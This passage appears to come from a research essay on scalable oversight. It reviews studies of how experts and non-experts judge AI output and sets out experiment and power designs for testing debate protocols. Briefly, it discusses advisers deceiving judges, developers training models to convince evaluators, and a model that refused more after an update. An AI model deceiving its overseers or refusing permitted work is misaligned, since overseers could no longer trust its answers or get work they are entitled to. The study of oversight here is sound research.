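In many oversight experiments, participants also give a probability, and the results on anchoring are more relevant to that task. If a model states that it is 95% confident, that number could influence both professionals' and students' estimates. Scoring rules that penalize confident mistakes, such as the one Michael and colleagues used for debates, make each estimate a kind of bet. Revealing the correct answer after every question then resembles the frequent feedback in Haigh and List's lottery. Professionals might react more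 strongly than students to such feedback, though traders may be unusual.

Deciding whether to defer to a model is somewhat like deciding whether to follow other players in a cascade. In the urn game, traders relied on their private draws more than students did, although the draws were equally informative for both groups. An expert overseer might also trust their own judgment more than a non-expert would, even where their expertise gives them no advantage. Traders also adjusted to the quality of other people's reasoning, but they learned the right answer after every round, and overseers often don't get that feedback.

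A single verdict can involve several of these tasks. A lawyer grading a model's advice about a contract might see at once that a precedent doesn't apply, then give a probability that depends partly on how confident the model sounded. An experiment with students could be a poor guide to whether the lawyer would spot the bad precedent but a good guide to how the model's confidence would affect the lawyer's probability.

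## Experts and non-experts checking AI output

Several experiments have recorded how people with different levels of expertise judge AI output. None tested experts and non-experts in debate or another multi-step protocol. Most tested the simplest kind of help, in which a person sees one suggestion from an AI system and then decides. These experiments are still the closest evidence on whether expertise changes how people respond to a model. Some also show how often experts agree with one another, which matters because oversight experiments often treat expert answers as correct.

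### Wrong suggestions about mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

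| Radiologists' experience | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Overall, with the AI wrong 30% of the time | Overall, if the AI were wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 61.7% | 76.7% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71.3% | 80.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the least experienced, but still got more than half of these cases wrong.

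The last two columns are weighted averages of the first two. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time, and only the most experienced group did at least that well. If radiologists reacted the same way to a more reliable AI, as the last column assumes, the gap between the most and least experienced groups would shrink from nearly 10 points to less than 4. A laboratory that tested overseers on a reliable model and looked only at their overall accuracy could conclude that expertise hardly matters, even if experts caught twice as many of the model's mistakes.

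*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that these figures do not apply directly to practice because the researchers simulated the AI. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how well each group would have done without one.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include that comparison. Nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI raised a false alarm on ten of them. The three inexperienced readers called these ten scans unremarkable in 63% of their readings without AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among the three moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among the three very experienced ones. Results from the inexperienced readers would have greatly overstated the harm to the very experienced ones,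 although three people are too few to establish that false alarms don't affect such experts.

The effect of an AI error on readers also depends on the type of error. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study from July 2026 in which ten readers examined mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. But when the AI had raised a false alarm on a healthy scan, the readers correctly cleared more cases with the AI (39%) than without it (21%). The tool gave each alarm a score, and low scores may have reassured them. The report does not break down the results by experience, so we don't know whether the most experienced readers caught more of the missed cancers.

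### Recognising bad advice and still following it

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray, a short case description and a piece of advice. The advice was accurate for six patients and inaccurate for two. People wrote all the advice, but the researchers told half the participants that it came from an AI system.

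| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis with accurate advice | about 90% | about 75% |
| Right diagnosis with inaccurate advice | about 50% | about 38% |
| Wrong both times the advice was inaccurate | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Right both times the advice was inaccurate | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| How much lower they rated inaccurate advice, in points | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The first two rows are calculated from the published differences and the shares in the next two rows. Bad advice lowered accuracy by 40 points among radiologists and 38 points among the other physicians. Expertise therefore changed the level of accuracy much more than it changed the effect of advice, so the less specialised physicians would have been a good proxy for radiologists in measuring that effect.

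The other physicians would have been a poor proxy for radiologists in rating the advice. Radiologists marked inaccurate advice down by two and a half times as much as the other physicians did, yet it still made their diagnoses less accurate. Radiologists also gave lower ratings to advice labelled as AI, but they were no less likely to follow it. An overseer's job resembles the rating task when they grade answers for training, and is closer to the diagnosis task when they decide whether to act on an answer. An experiment on one of these jobs could give the wrong idea of how much expertise matters for the other.

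*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar split among radiology residents, doctors still training in the specialty. They classified breast images and recommended what to do next, sometimes after seeing a wrong risk estimate from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases where residents classified the image correctly, they still changed their recommendation to match the wrong estimate. They paired a wrong classification with the right recommendation in only 4.3%. The residents often knew enough to reject the estimate but acted on it anyway, so more knowledge alone might not have prevented these errors.

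Most participants in Gaube and colleagues' experiment were early in their careers, which may help explain why specialists resisted bad advice less there than in the mammography experiment. Among the radiologists, those with more years of experience diagnosed more accurately. An experiment that records only job titles would not distinguish expertise that comes from having a specialty from expertise that comes from long practice within it.

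### What medical studies show together

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice. Of those that compared how much the advice improved performance:

- Nine found that it helped experts and non-experts about equally.
- Six found that it helped non-experts more.
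- Two found that it helped experts more.

Many of the nine may have been too small to detect a difference, as with the elite samples in political science. Experts also have less room to improve. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, the 117 internal and emergency physicians benefited from correct advice with an explanation, but the 106 radiologists already diagnosed most cases correctly, so the advice could add little. The researchers had planned for 128 people in each group and warn that they may have missed small differences between the groups.

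The reviewed studies had mixed results on whether experts defer to AI less than non-experts do. Five found that experts followed AI recommendations less often, and another five found no clear relationship with expertise. Two found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice, which is the more useful result for oversight.

Jackson and colleagues included only studies with at least 30 participants, which excluded the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues and the one on aneurysms. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical work, and only three used large language models. All the participants were health professionals, so the "non-experts" were much closer in expertise to the experts than a crowdworker is to a lawyer. Nine of 17 comparisons found equal benefits for both groups across this fairly narrow gap, and we should expect fewer to do so across a wider one.

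Comparisons between separate studies are even harder to interpret. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that dermatologists' reliance on AI differed from that of non-experts in an earlier study. Those non-experts were assigning pictures to periods of art history, a low-risk task with little in common with diagnosis, so the difference could come from the people, the task or the stakes.

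### Experts who decide before seeing the model's answer

The medical experiments mostly tested what happens when an expert sees AI advice before committing to an answer. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2024) kept the expert and AI judgments separate. It used answers from 171 neuroscience experts who saw two versions of a research abstract, one with the real results and one with altered results. The experts chose the version they thought was real and rated their confidence. Three versions of the language model Llama 2 chose between the same abstracts and were slightly more accurate than the experts.

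The researchers combined the answers with a formula:

P(first version is real) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + b_H·x_H + b_M·x_M))

Here x_H is the expert's confidence, positive if the expert chose the first version and negative if the second, and x_M is the same for the model. The weights b_H and b_M reflect how well each one's confidence predicted the right answer on other questions. Adding an expert improved every combination of models, even though the experts were less accurate than the models on average. Different questions were difficult for experts and models, so an expert's confident answer could correct a model's low-confidence one.

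This result is more hopeful than Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people tend to make a stronger AI's answers worse. The experts in Yáñez and colleagues' study could not defer to the model, because they never saw its answer and a formula made the final decision. All the participants were experts, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came from their knowledge. A non-expert who was guessing would add nothing under this formula.

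### When a search engine does not help

GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions on which Khan and colleagues tried debates, directly measures how much expertise helps when people can look things up. Specialists who had a doctorate in the question's field, or were studying for one, were right 65% of the time. Highly skilled people from other fields were right 34% of the time, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour on the average question.

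Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. Using the same correction for guessing as earlier, we estimate that the specialists knew the answers to about 53% of the questions and the others to about 12%. The gap would be smaller on everyday professional questions, because the creators wanted questions that a web search would not solve. It still shows that intelligent outsiders with time and a search engine do not match specialists. This fits Recchia and colleagues' experiment, in which 20 minutes of research did not improve answers.

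Neither the experts nor the non-experts saw AI output in the GPQA tests, so their scores are baselines and don't measure how much either group would gain from an oversight protocol. A model's explanation could narrow the gap between the groups by showing non-experts what to look for, or widen it by giving them a convincing wrong answer.

The early critique experiments are less informative about expertise. Saunders and colleagues paid annotators to find flaws in summaries of texts they could read themselves, so the task needed patience more than specialist knowledge. McAleese and colleagues' later experiment used contractors paid to review code, who are much closer to the people who would do this work at an AI laboratory. Contractors working with an AI critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs. Both experiments tested whether critiques help,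 and neither compared annotators with specialists.

### Crowdworkers who rate more generously

Much human feedback on AI consists of ratings, which often have no answer key. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, collected ratings of 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to support them. Three communication experts, a larger group of crowdworkers and several language models answered the same 21 questions, such as how far the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions.

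The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 1 for identical ratings and 0 for chance-level agreement. The median across the 21 questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. (The paper's discussion gives the second figure as 0.20, but the median of the 21 published values is 0.33.) The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the questions.

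More generous ratings would be a fairly harmless difference if crowdworkers still put the conversations in the same order as experts. The form of weighted kappa used here lets us check whether generosity could explain the low agreement:

kappa = 2·r·s₁·s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

In this formula, r is the correlation between the two groups' ratings, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages. If both groups' ratings had the same spread and exactly the same order, kappa would fall to 0.33 only if the crowd's average were two standard deviations above the experts', a very large shift on a scale of three to seven points. The crowd almost certainly ordered the conversations differently too, so developers could not recover the experts' opinions by subtracting a constant.

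Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a supporter replies, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts saw this as dismissive because it treats a personal difficulty as something everybody has. One crowdworker agreed, another thought it validated the person's emotions, and two others saw it as encouragement or understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding, while no two experts disagreed in this way.

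Crowdworkers with an hour of training rated one set of conversations. The researchers conclude that the training did not close the gap with experts. However, agreement with the experts on the three questions for these conversations was 0.37, 0.51 and 0.70, compared with a median of 0.26 for the other 18 questions. The three questions also used a simpler scale and different conversations, so the training may not be why agreement was higher. But it would be wrong to assume that all crowdworkers are equally far from experts.

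The experts may also have been wrong. For six of the questions, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who had asked for support. The crowd's ratings agreed with these more closely than the experts' did (0.33 compared with 0.11). The researchers suggest that both the crowd and the support seekers may have inflated their ratings out of politeness. But if a developer wants to know whether users feel understood, the users' own opinions still matter, and the crowd predicted them better than the experts did.

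Language models agreed with the experts much more than the crowd did, with a median kappa of 0.60. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found the same ordering for political texts. They took 100 texts from each of 14 published studies and had 13 language models, 165 crowdworkers and three doctoral students classify them using the same written rules. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and crowdworkers agreed with the students considerably less often. A model could therefore be a better proxy than a crowdworker for how an expert would rate a text. Using a model as a proxy for an expert who is checking that model's own output would be risky, because the model may not recognise its own mistakes.

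Nakamura and colleagues also found that people and models disagreed about the same texts, and that clearer rules increased agreement. Some of the apparent effect of expertise in rating experiments may therefore come from experts and crowdworkers interpreting vague instructions differently.

### How often experts agree with each other

Even specialists' answers on GPQA differed from the official ones about a third of the time, or about a quarter after excluding clear mistakes they later recognised. When there is no official answer, researchers usually rely on expert opinion, which can be much less stable.

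In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience to judge research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four of them scored each proposal independently, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

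Agreement was 53% before the discussions, barely above chance, and 49% across all the revised judgments after discussion. It reached 68% only among revised judgments that researchers made with strong confidence. To build a benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals where a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these labels.

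To see what such figures imply, suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert picks it with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If an oversight experiment uses one expert's labels as its answer key, some of the overseers' right answers will count as wrong. As long as the overseers' mistakes are unrelated to the expert's, a protocol's measured benefit shrinks:

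measured gain = true gain × (2q − 1)

| Expert judgments | Agreement | Implied accuracy of one expert (q) | How a true gain of 12 points would appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% | 3 points |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 80% | 7 points |
| The 92 selected pairs | 77% | 87% | 9 points |

Researchers could still detect a useful protocol with the selected pairs, but with the unfiltered judgments, a protocol that greatly improved non-experts' verdicts would appear to do almost nothing. The 77% is uncertain because it comes from 85 pairs and the same proposals appear in several of them. Even if the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 68% to 86%.

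The filtering keeps only the comparisons on which an expert felt sure and saw a large difference, and these may also be the easiest for non-experts. If students matched the experts on these 92 pairs, we would not know whether they could do so on the closer decisions that a research manager faces every week.

Judging by recordings of the discussions, about a third of the disagreements came from misread proposals, unclear writing or unfamiliarity with earlier work. More time could reduce these. The researchers had about six minutes to assess each proposal alone and four to discuss it, which a reader of *TASTE* objected was too little for a considered opinion. More time would probably do less to settle another 44% of the disagreements, which came from different expectations about what would work or different views of how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and chances of success.

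Doctors disagree about AI output too. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of AI answers to medical questions in their own specialties. Two physicians who saw the same pair agreed about 75% of the time, but much of this agreement would happen by chance. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for accuracy, usefulness, completeness and the quality of sources, and only 0.09 for how easily a doctor could verify the answer.

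The physicians nevertheless preferred the specialised medical tool OpenEvidence to three general-purpose models on every measure, although the company helped run the study and about half the physicians already had accounts with it. Averaging over hundreds of comparisons removes much of the noise in individual opinions, so a panel of experts can be a good standard for ranking AI systems even when one expert's verdict on one answer is a poor standard for grading an overseer. Language models making the same comparisons mostly agreed on the winner but ranked the other systems differently, so they could not have replaced the physicians as easily as they might replace experts in Kumar and colleagues' study.

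### Can experts write down their standards?

Experts may be unable to explain exactly how they judge. If they could, laboratories could give their rules to everyone, and the difference between experts and non-experts might shrink. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine technology experts scored business proposals and later described their criteria. The researchers used a small language model to predict each expert's scores. Adding an expert's stated criteria to information about their background made the predictions worse for seven of the nine. The experts may have relied on knowledge they could not put into words, or they may have invented tidy reasons afterwards. The model may also have been too weak to use the criteria well.

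Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, had more success with news reporting. Their company, Forum AI, interviewed senior experts about specific AI answers, turned the interviews into written standards and revised the standards until other experts could apply them consistently. The experts then agreed well on the quality of sources and the neutrality of answers. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.69 to 0.83.

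These results are compatible, because experts can learn to apply a shared rule even if it doesn't describe how each of them judged before. Such agreement shows that the rule is clear, but the answers that pass may not be better. If nobody managed to write down an important consideration, everyone's ratings would leave it out.

Goldfarb and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argue that expert intuition can be trusted only when the environment has regular patterns and the expert has had long practice with feedback. A radiologist can often learn from a biopsy whether a suspicious scan showed cancer, but a safety researcher who rejects a proposal will rarely find out whether it would have worked. By this test, specialists are a better standard for mammograms than for research ideas, and we have more reason to expect them to outperform non-experts at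 reading mammograms.

### When experts agree and are wrong

High agreement can also come from a shared mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* focuses on what it calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One of its examples is the luminiferous aether, which nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. A panel of the best physicists of 1880 would have agreed that it existed. Experiments eventually corrected them, but researchers who wrongly judge a powerful AI system to be safe may not get a chance to correct their mistake.

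Debate and similar protocols are meant to make difficult judgments easier by breaking them into parts that a person can check. The paper argues that this may not be enough when the parts depend on one another. Suppose five experiments all suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are misleading is one in 100,000. If they all rely on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as one in ten. Experts could check every experiment, find no mistakes and still disagree by a factor of 10,000 about the risk, because they disagree about how independent the errors are.

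None of the studies with answer keys tested the ability to combine related experiments. Radiologists are better than medical students at spotting a wrong suggestion, but that is poor evidence that AI researchers would have a similar advantage over non-experts in combining five related experiments. An oversight experiment that compared non-experts with a panel of AI researchers could not settle the question either, because both groups might accept the same false assumption.

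## Designing an experiment that can speak about experts

The missing experiment would give experts and non-experts the same protocol and the same questions, then compare how much each group gains. For example, a laboratory might want to know whether debate would help commercial lawyers check a model's advice about contracts.

### Choosing the overseer and the claim

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) asks researchers to define the target population by its subject expertise and AI literacy (skill in using AI). It also suggests a standard sentence for reporting results. A study of lawyers might use it this way: "Among commercial lawyers who regularly check model output, debate changed accuracy on contract questions by X points compared with open consultancy, over one month." Researchers who had tested only students would not have measured this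 effect on lawyers.

Which groups the laboratory needs to test depends on the claim it wants to make. If it only wants to know whether debate helps lawyers, it can test lawyers alone. It needs to test non-experts as well only if it wants to know whether they can stand in for lawyers in later experiments.

Researchers often recruit a different population from the one they want to study because of limited budgets. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run experiments on how AI affects human performance. One had studied legal work but recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. This substitution can change the result. In Kahan and colleagues' experiment on political bias, law students were closer to the public than to lawyers.

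### Measuring expertise and crossing it with the protocol

Researchers should measure expertise with a test, because self-reports are unreliable. In Liu and colleagues' study of debates about detective stories, judges' accuracy did not rise with any of four kinds of self-reported experience, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

Participants in the contract experiment might be members of the public, law students, new lawyers and experienced lawyers. They could each answer questions like those in the experiment alone, then look for known errors in a model's answers, to give separate scores for legal knowledge and for skill at checking AI. With several levels of expertise, researchers can see whether the effect of debate changes gradually or only above some threshold, and can reweight the results to match a particular group of overseers.

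The researchers then randomly assign people at each level to debate or to a baseline. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends measuring expertise first and, in experiments with fewer than 500 people, randomising within blocks of similar participants. Otherwise most of the best lawyers could end up in one condition by chance.

Every participant should also have some practice with AI before the test begins. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected complete novices to gain little from a model because they don't know how to use it, but thought they might succeed at the same task six months later. Similarly, a lawyer's first debate may not show how well they would perform with practice.

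### Separating skill from the gap

If every participant faces the same model, the most skilled people also have the smallest capability gap. Suppose the overseer's skill is s, the model's is m, and the protocol effect is:

effect = a + b·s + c·(m − s)

Here b is the influence of the overseer's own skill and c is the influence of the gap. With one model, m is a constant, so the formula becomes:

effect = (a + c·m) + (b − c)·s

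The experiment can estimate only the difference b − c. Adding a second model solves this, because m then changes while s stays the same. With invented scores on a common test, the gaps would be:

| | Weaker model (score 70) | Stronger model (score 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Students (score 40) | 30 | 50 |
| Lawyers (score 60) | 10 | 30 |

Under the relational reading, only the gap between overseer and model matters, so students with the weaker model and lawyers with the stronger one should gain equally. If only the overseer's own skill matters, each group should gain the same amount with either model.

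A stronger model also makes different mistakes and argues better, so using one changes more than the size of the gap. Researchers can instead keep the same model and vary what the lawyers see, for example by showing half of them the whole contract and the other half only the clauses that the debaters quote. This varies the gap in information, which may not have the same effect as a gap in skill. If both methods gave similar results, we could be more confident that the size of the gap caused them.

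Whichever models they choose, researchers need versions that won't change. One interviewee in Paskov and colleagues' study found that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, and the interviewee could no longer access the earlier version.

### Realistic error rates

If a model is right 95% of the time, a lawyer who reviews 40 of its answers will see only two wrong ones. Twenty lawyers would see 40 wrong answers in total, and if they caught half, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate would run from about 35% to 65%. This imprecision is a serious weakness because catching errors is the main purpose of oversight.

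Researchers could include more wrong answers, as Recchia and colleagues did with a model that was wrong a quarter of the time, and then recombine the results:

accuracy in deployment = 0.95 × accuracy when the model is right + 0.05 × accuracy when it is wrong

This works only if lawyers treat a given answer the same way at both error rates. In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu (2025) describe one model of human behaviour in which people who discover more of an algorithm's mistakes follow its advice less often. An experiment with many errors could therefore make lawyers look more vigilant than they would be at work.

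The laboratory could show some lawyers answers with a 5% error rate and others answers with a 25% error rate, then check whether the two groups react differently to the same wrong answers. It could also withhold the correct answers until the end, since Raji and Liu's mechanism depends on people finding out about the mistakes.

### Baselines that are hard to beat

Plain deference, which means accepting every answer the model gives, is the easiest baseline to measure because researchers only need to score those answers. Suppose lawyers are right 85% of the time alone and 94% with debate, while the model is right 95% of the time. Debate helps the lawyers, but accepting every model answer would still be slightly more accurate.

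Open consultancy needs its own group of participants, because comparing it with debate shows whether debate helps lawyers more than reading the model's answer and reasons would. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary consultancy lets researchers study reactions to right and wrong answers with equal precision. But ordinary consultancy cannot show how knowing the model's real answer biases a judge. Roger proposed a baseline that is even harder to beat, in which developers first train the adviser to convince evaluators.

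An unaided group is useful too, but its members may secretly use a chatbot. Some of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested monitoring participants, or holding an "amnesty" after the experiment in which participants can admit to using one without losing their pay.

Outcomes other than accuracy are also worth recording. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that experiments designed around debate do not generalise to other protocols. They propose measuring how much better an adviser scores by telling the truth than by deceiving the judge. This would show whether a protocol is suitable for training models as well as for checking them.

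### Including an effect that should exist

If debate helps neither lawyers nor students, the result will be as hard to interpret as those of the political experiments in which neither elites nor the public responded, so the laboratory needs to know that its experiment could have detected a benefit.

Assay sensitivity is drug regulators' term for a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) warns that two treatments will look similar if neither works under the conditions of the trial. This happens because some established drugs, such as those for depression, often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) considers three groups scientifically ideal: the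 new treatment, an established one and a placebo. Comparing the established treatment with the placebo then shows whether the trial could detect an effective treatment.

Oversight experiments rarely raise the ethical problem that placebos can in medicine, because nobody acts on the verdicts. In the contract experiment, a third group could receive a short note, checked in advance, pointing to the clause that settles the question. The note should help both students and lawyers. If it helps neither, we can learn very little from a null result for debate.

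The known effect should not be much larger than the one the researchers hope to find, because detecting such a large effect would show only that participants were paying attention. If a note raises accuracy by 30 percentage points, the researchers could attach it to a third of the questions. The average gain would then be 10 points, and they could test whether the experiment can detect a gain of that size.

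### The cost of one verdict per person

Suppose the laboratory wants to detect a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed in each condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3] / 0.1² ≈ 353

That makes 706 people if each gives one verdict. Detecting an equally large difference between lawyers' gains and students' gains takes four times as many:

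| Aim | People needed, with one verdict each |
|---|---|
| Detect a 10-point gain in one group | 706 |
| Detect a 10-point difference between two groups' gains | about 2,800 |
| Detect a 5-point difference between two groups' gains | about 11,300 |

*Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter threshold of p < .005 for new claims about AI's effects, which would raise the first two figures to about 1,200 and 4,800. The 16 experiments that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. If each participant gave one verdict, an experiment of that size would have only about a 20% chance of detecting a real gain of 10 points.

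### Few experts, many questions

Half of those 2,800 people would have to be lawyers, and nobody is likely to recruit 1,400 lawyers for one question each. Researchers can instead ask a few experts to judge many questions. Verdicts from the same person are not independent, however, because a good judge tends to be right more often on all of them. If each judge answers k questions and the correlation between two verdicts from the same judge is ρ, then:

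effective verdicts = total verdicts / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

If 20 experts each judge 40 questions and verdicts by the same expert have a correlation of 0.05, the 800 verdicts carry as much information as 800 / 2.95 ≈ 271 independent ones. Even with unlimited questions, these 20 experts could supply the equivalent of at most 20 / 0.05 = 400. Forty experts judging 20 questions each would supply about 410 from the same total of 800 verdicts.

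These figures apply if each expert uses only one protocol. If each expert judges 20 questions with debate and 20 with the baseline, a strong judge raises both averages, so general ability cancels out of the comparison. The 800 verdicts then give as much precision as 800 / 0.95 ≈ 842 independent ones.

That figure assumes that debate helps every expert equally on every question. The table shows what happens if it does not:

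| Design with 20 experts and 800 verdicts | Effective verdicts | Gain detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Each expert uses one protocol | 271 | 16 points |
| Each expert uses both protocols | 842 | 9 points |
| Both, and the gain varies between experts (standard deviation 10 points) | 574 | 11 points |
| Both, and the gain also varies between the same 40 questions (standard deviation 20 points) | 350 | 14 points |

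If each lawyer uses both protocols, using one may affect how they judge under the other. Raji and Liu argue that people may respond to advice differently if they see it in only some cases, because they want to decide consistently. A lawyer who has just judged several debates might also start looking for counterarguments when reading a single answer. Researchers can limit this by having each lawyer finish one protocol, chosen at random, before starting the other. They can then check whether the first half alone gives a similar result. Each question should appear under both protocols, but no lawyer should see it twice.

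The last row of the table shows why researchers also need plenty of questions. In an extreme example from *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), 15 experts predicted which version of a web page had won each of 50 tests. The experts agreed so strongly that they were equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts, and their majority vote was right on only 24 of the 50 tests. Adding more experts with the same beliefs would hardly have improved the result.

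Some published designs have been very small. For *Roleplay-doh* (2024), researchers simulated their analysis in advance and concluded that five counsellors judging 25 pairs of AI-simulated patients would give more than 80% power. A design this small can be enough to detect a large effect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that a common design in language research, with three workers rating 100 items, usually has too little power. Detecting a difference of 5% of the rating scale would take ten or more ratings per item, even under favourable assumptions. Researchers can check with little effort whether a planned design has enough power by simulating the analysis before recruiting anyone.

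### Testing for equivalence

To use students in place of lawyers, the laboratory needs evidence that debate affects both groups similarly, and a finding of "no significant difference" is not enough. Suppose debate adds 12 points for 1,000 non-experts and 5 points for 20 lawyers, who each judge 40 questions as in the third row of the table. The difference is −7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −15 to +1. This difference is not statistically significant, but the interval is also consistent with debate making the lawyers less accurate.

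The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* explains that no experiment can show that a difference is exactly zero. Researchers can only show that it is too small to matter. In an equivalence test, they choose a margin, such as 5 points, before seeing the data, and conclude that the effects are equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5. The interval from −15 to +1 fails this test because it extends below −5.

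The margin must be smaller than the gain the laboratory cares about. If students gained 12 points and the lawyers' gain were within 5 points of that, lawyers would gain at least 7. But if students gained only 4 points, lawyers could lose a point and still be within the margin. The FDA guidance sets a similar limit for drugs, because a drug with no effect could pass if the margin were too wide.

A laboratory that doesn't mind if lawyers gain more than students can run a non-inferiority test, which checks only the lower limit. The lawyers' result in the example above would fail this test too.

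If the true difference is zero and each person gives one verdict, an equivalence test with a 5-point margin needs about 15,100 people for an 80% chance of passing. Far fewer are needed if each person judges 40 questions and uses both protocols. In that design, if the gain varies between people by 10 points and debate helps most on the same questions for both groups, the laboratory would need about 150 lawyers alongside 1,000 non-experts for a 5-point margin, or about 35 for a 10-point margin.

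PYMNTS reported that some lawyers earn $400 an hour for training models. At that rate, 40 verdicts of 20 minutes each would cost about $5,300 per lawyer. The total would be about $107,000 for 20 lawyers, $190,000 for 35 and $800,000 for 150. These sums are large for an academic group but small for a laboratory that already pays professionals to grade its models.

### Cheaper substitutes for experts

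Researchers could randomly assign half of the non-experts to take a short course on contract law. Any difference in how debate affects the two halves must then come from the course or from chance. Comparing students with lawyers cannot isolate the effect of knowledge, because the groups also differ in age, pay and motivation. However, a few days of training can teach rules but not the judgment that comes from years of practice, so the result may not extend to experienced lawyers.

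Professionals can also act as non-experts outside their own field. Suppose lawyers and doctors both judge debates about contracts and about treatments. Each person is then an expert on half the questions and an outsider on the rest:

effect of expertise = average gain in one's own field − average gain in the other field

General intelligence, conscientiousness and attitudes to AI largely cancel out because the same people are in both the expert and non-expert groups. Including both professions also prevents the result from depending on whether contracts or treatments are harder to debate. The design still requires professional pay, but each participant provides data for both groups. It would not show how crowdworkers differ from professionals working outside their field, so it is a better test of how much subject knowledge matters than of whether crowdworkers can stand in for experts.

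A small group of experts can check a much larger group of non-experts. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) used 28 writers with teaching experience and 131 lay judges to compare human and AI writing. In an oversight experiment, the cheap verdicts can make the expert ones more informative if both groups judge some of the same questions. Suppose non-experts judge N questions and experts judge a random n of them. If r is the correlation between the two groups' verdicts, a standard formula gives:

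effective expert verdicts = n / [1 − r²(1 − n/N)]

If the squared correlation (r²) between expert and lay verdicts is 0.5, combining 200 expert verdicts with 1,000 lay ones gives an estimate as precise as 333 expert verdicts would alone. At an r² of 0.2, the equivalent is only 238. The non-experts can be less accurate than the experts as long as they find the same questions easy or difficult, because the expert verdicts correct any consistent bias in the lay ones.

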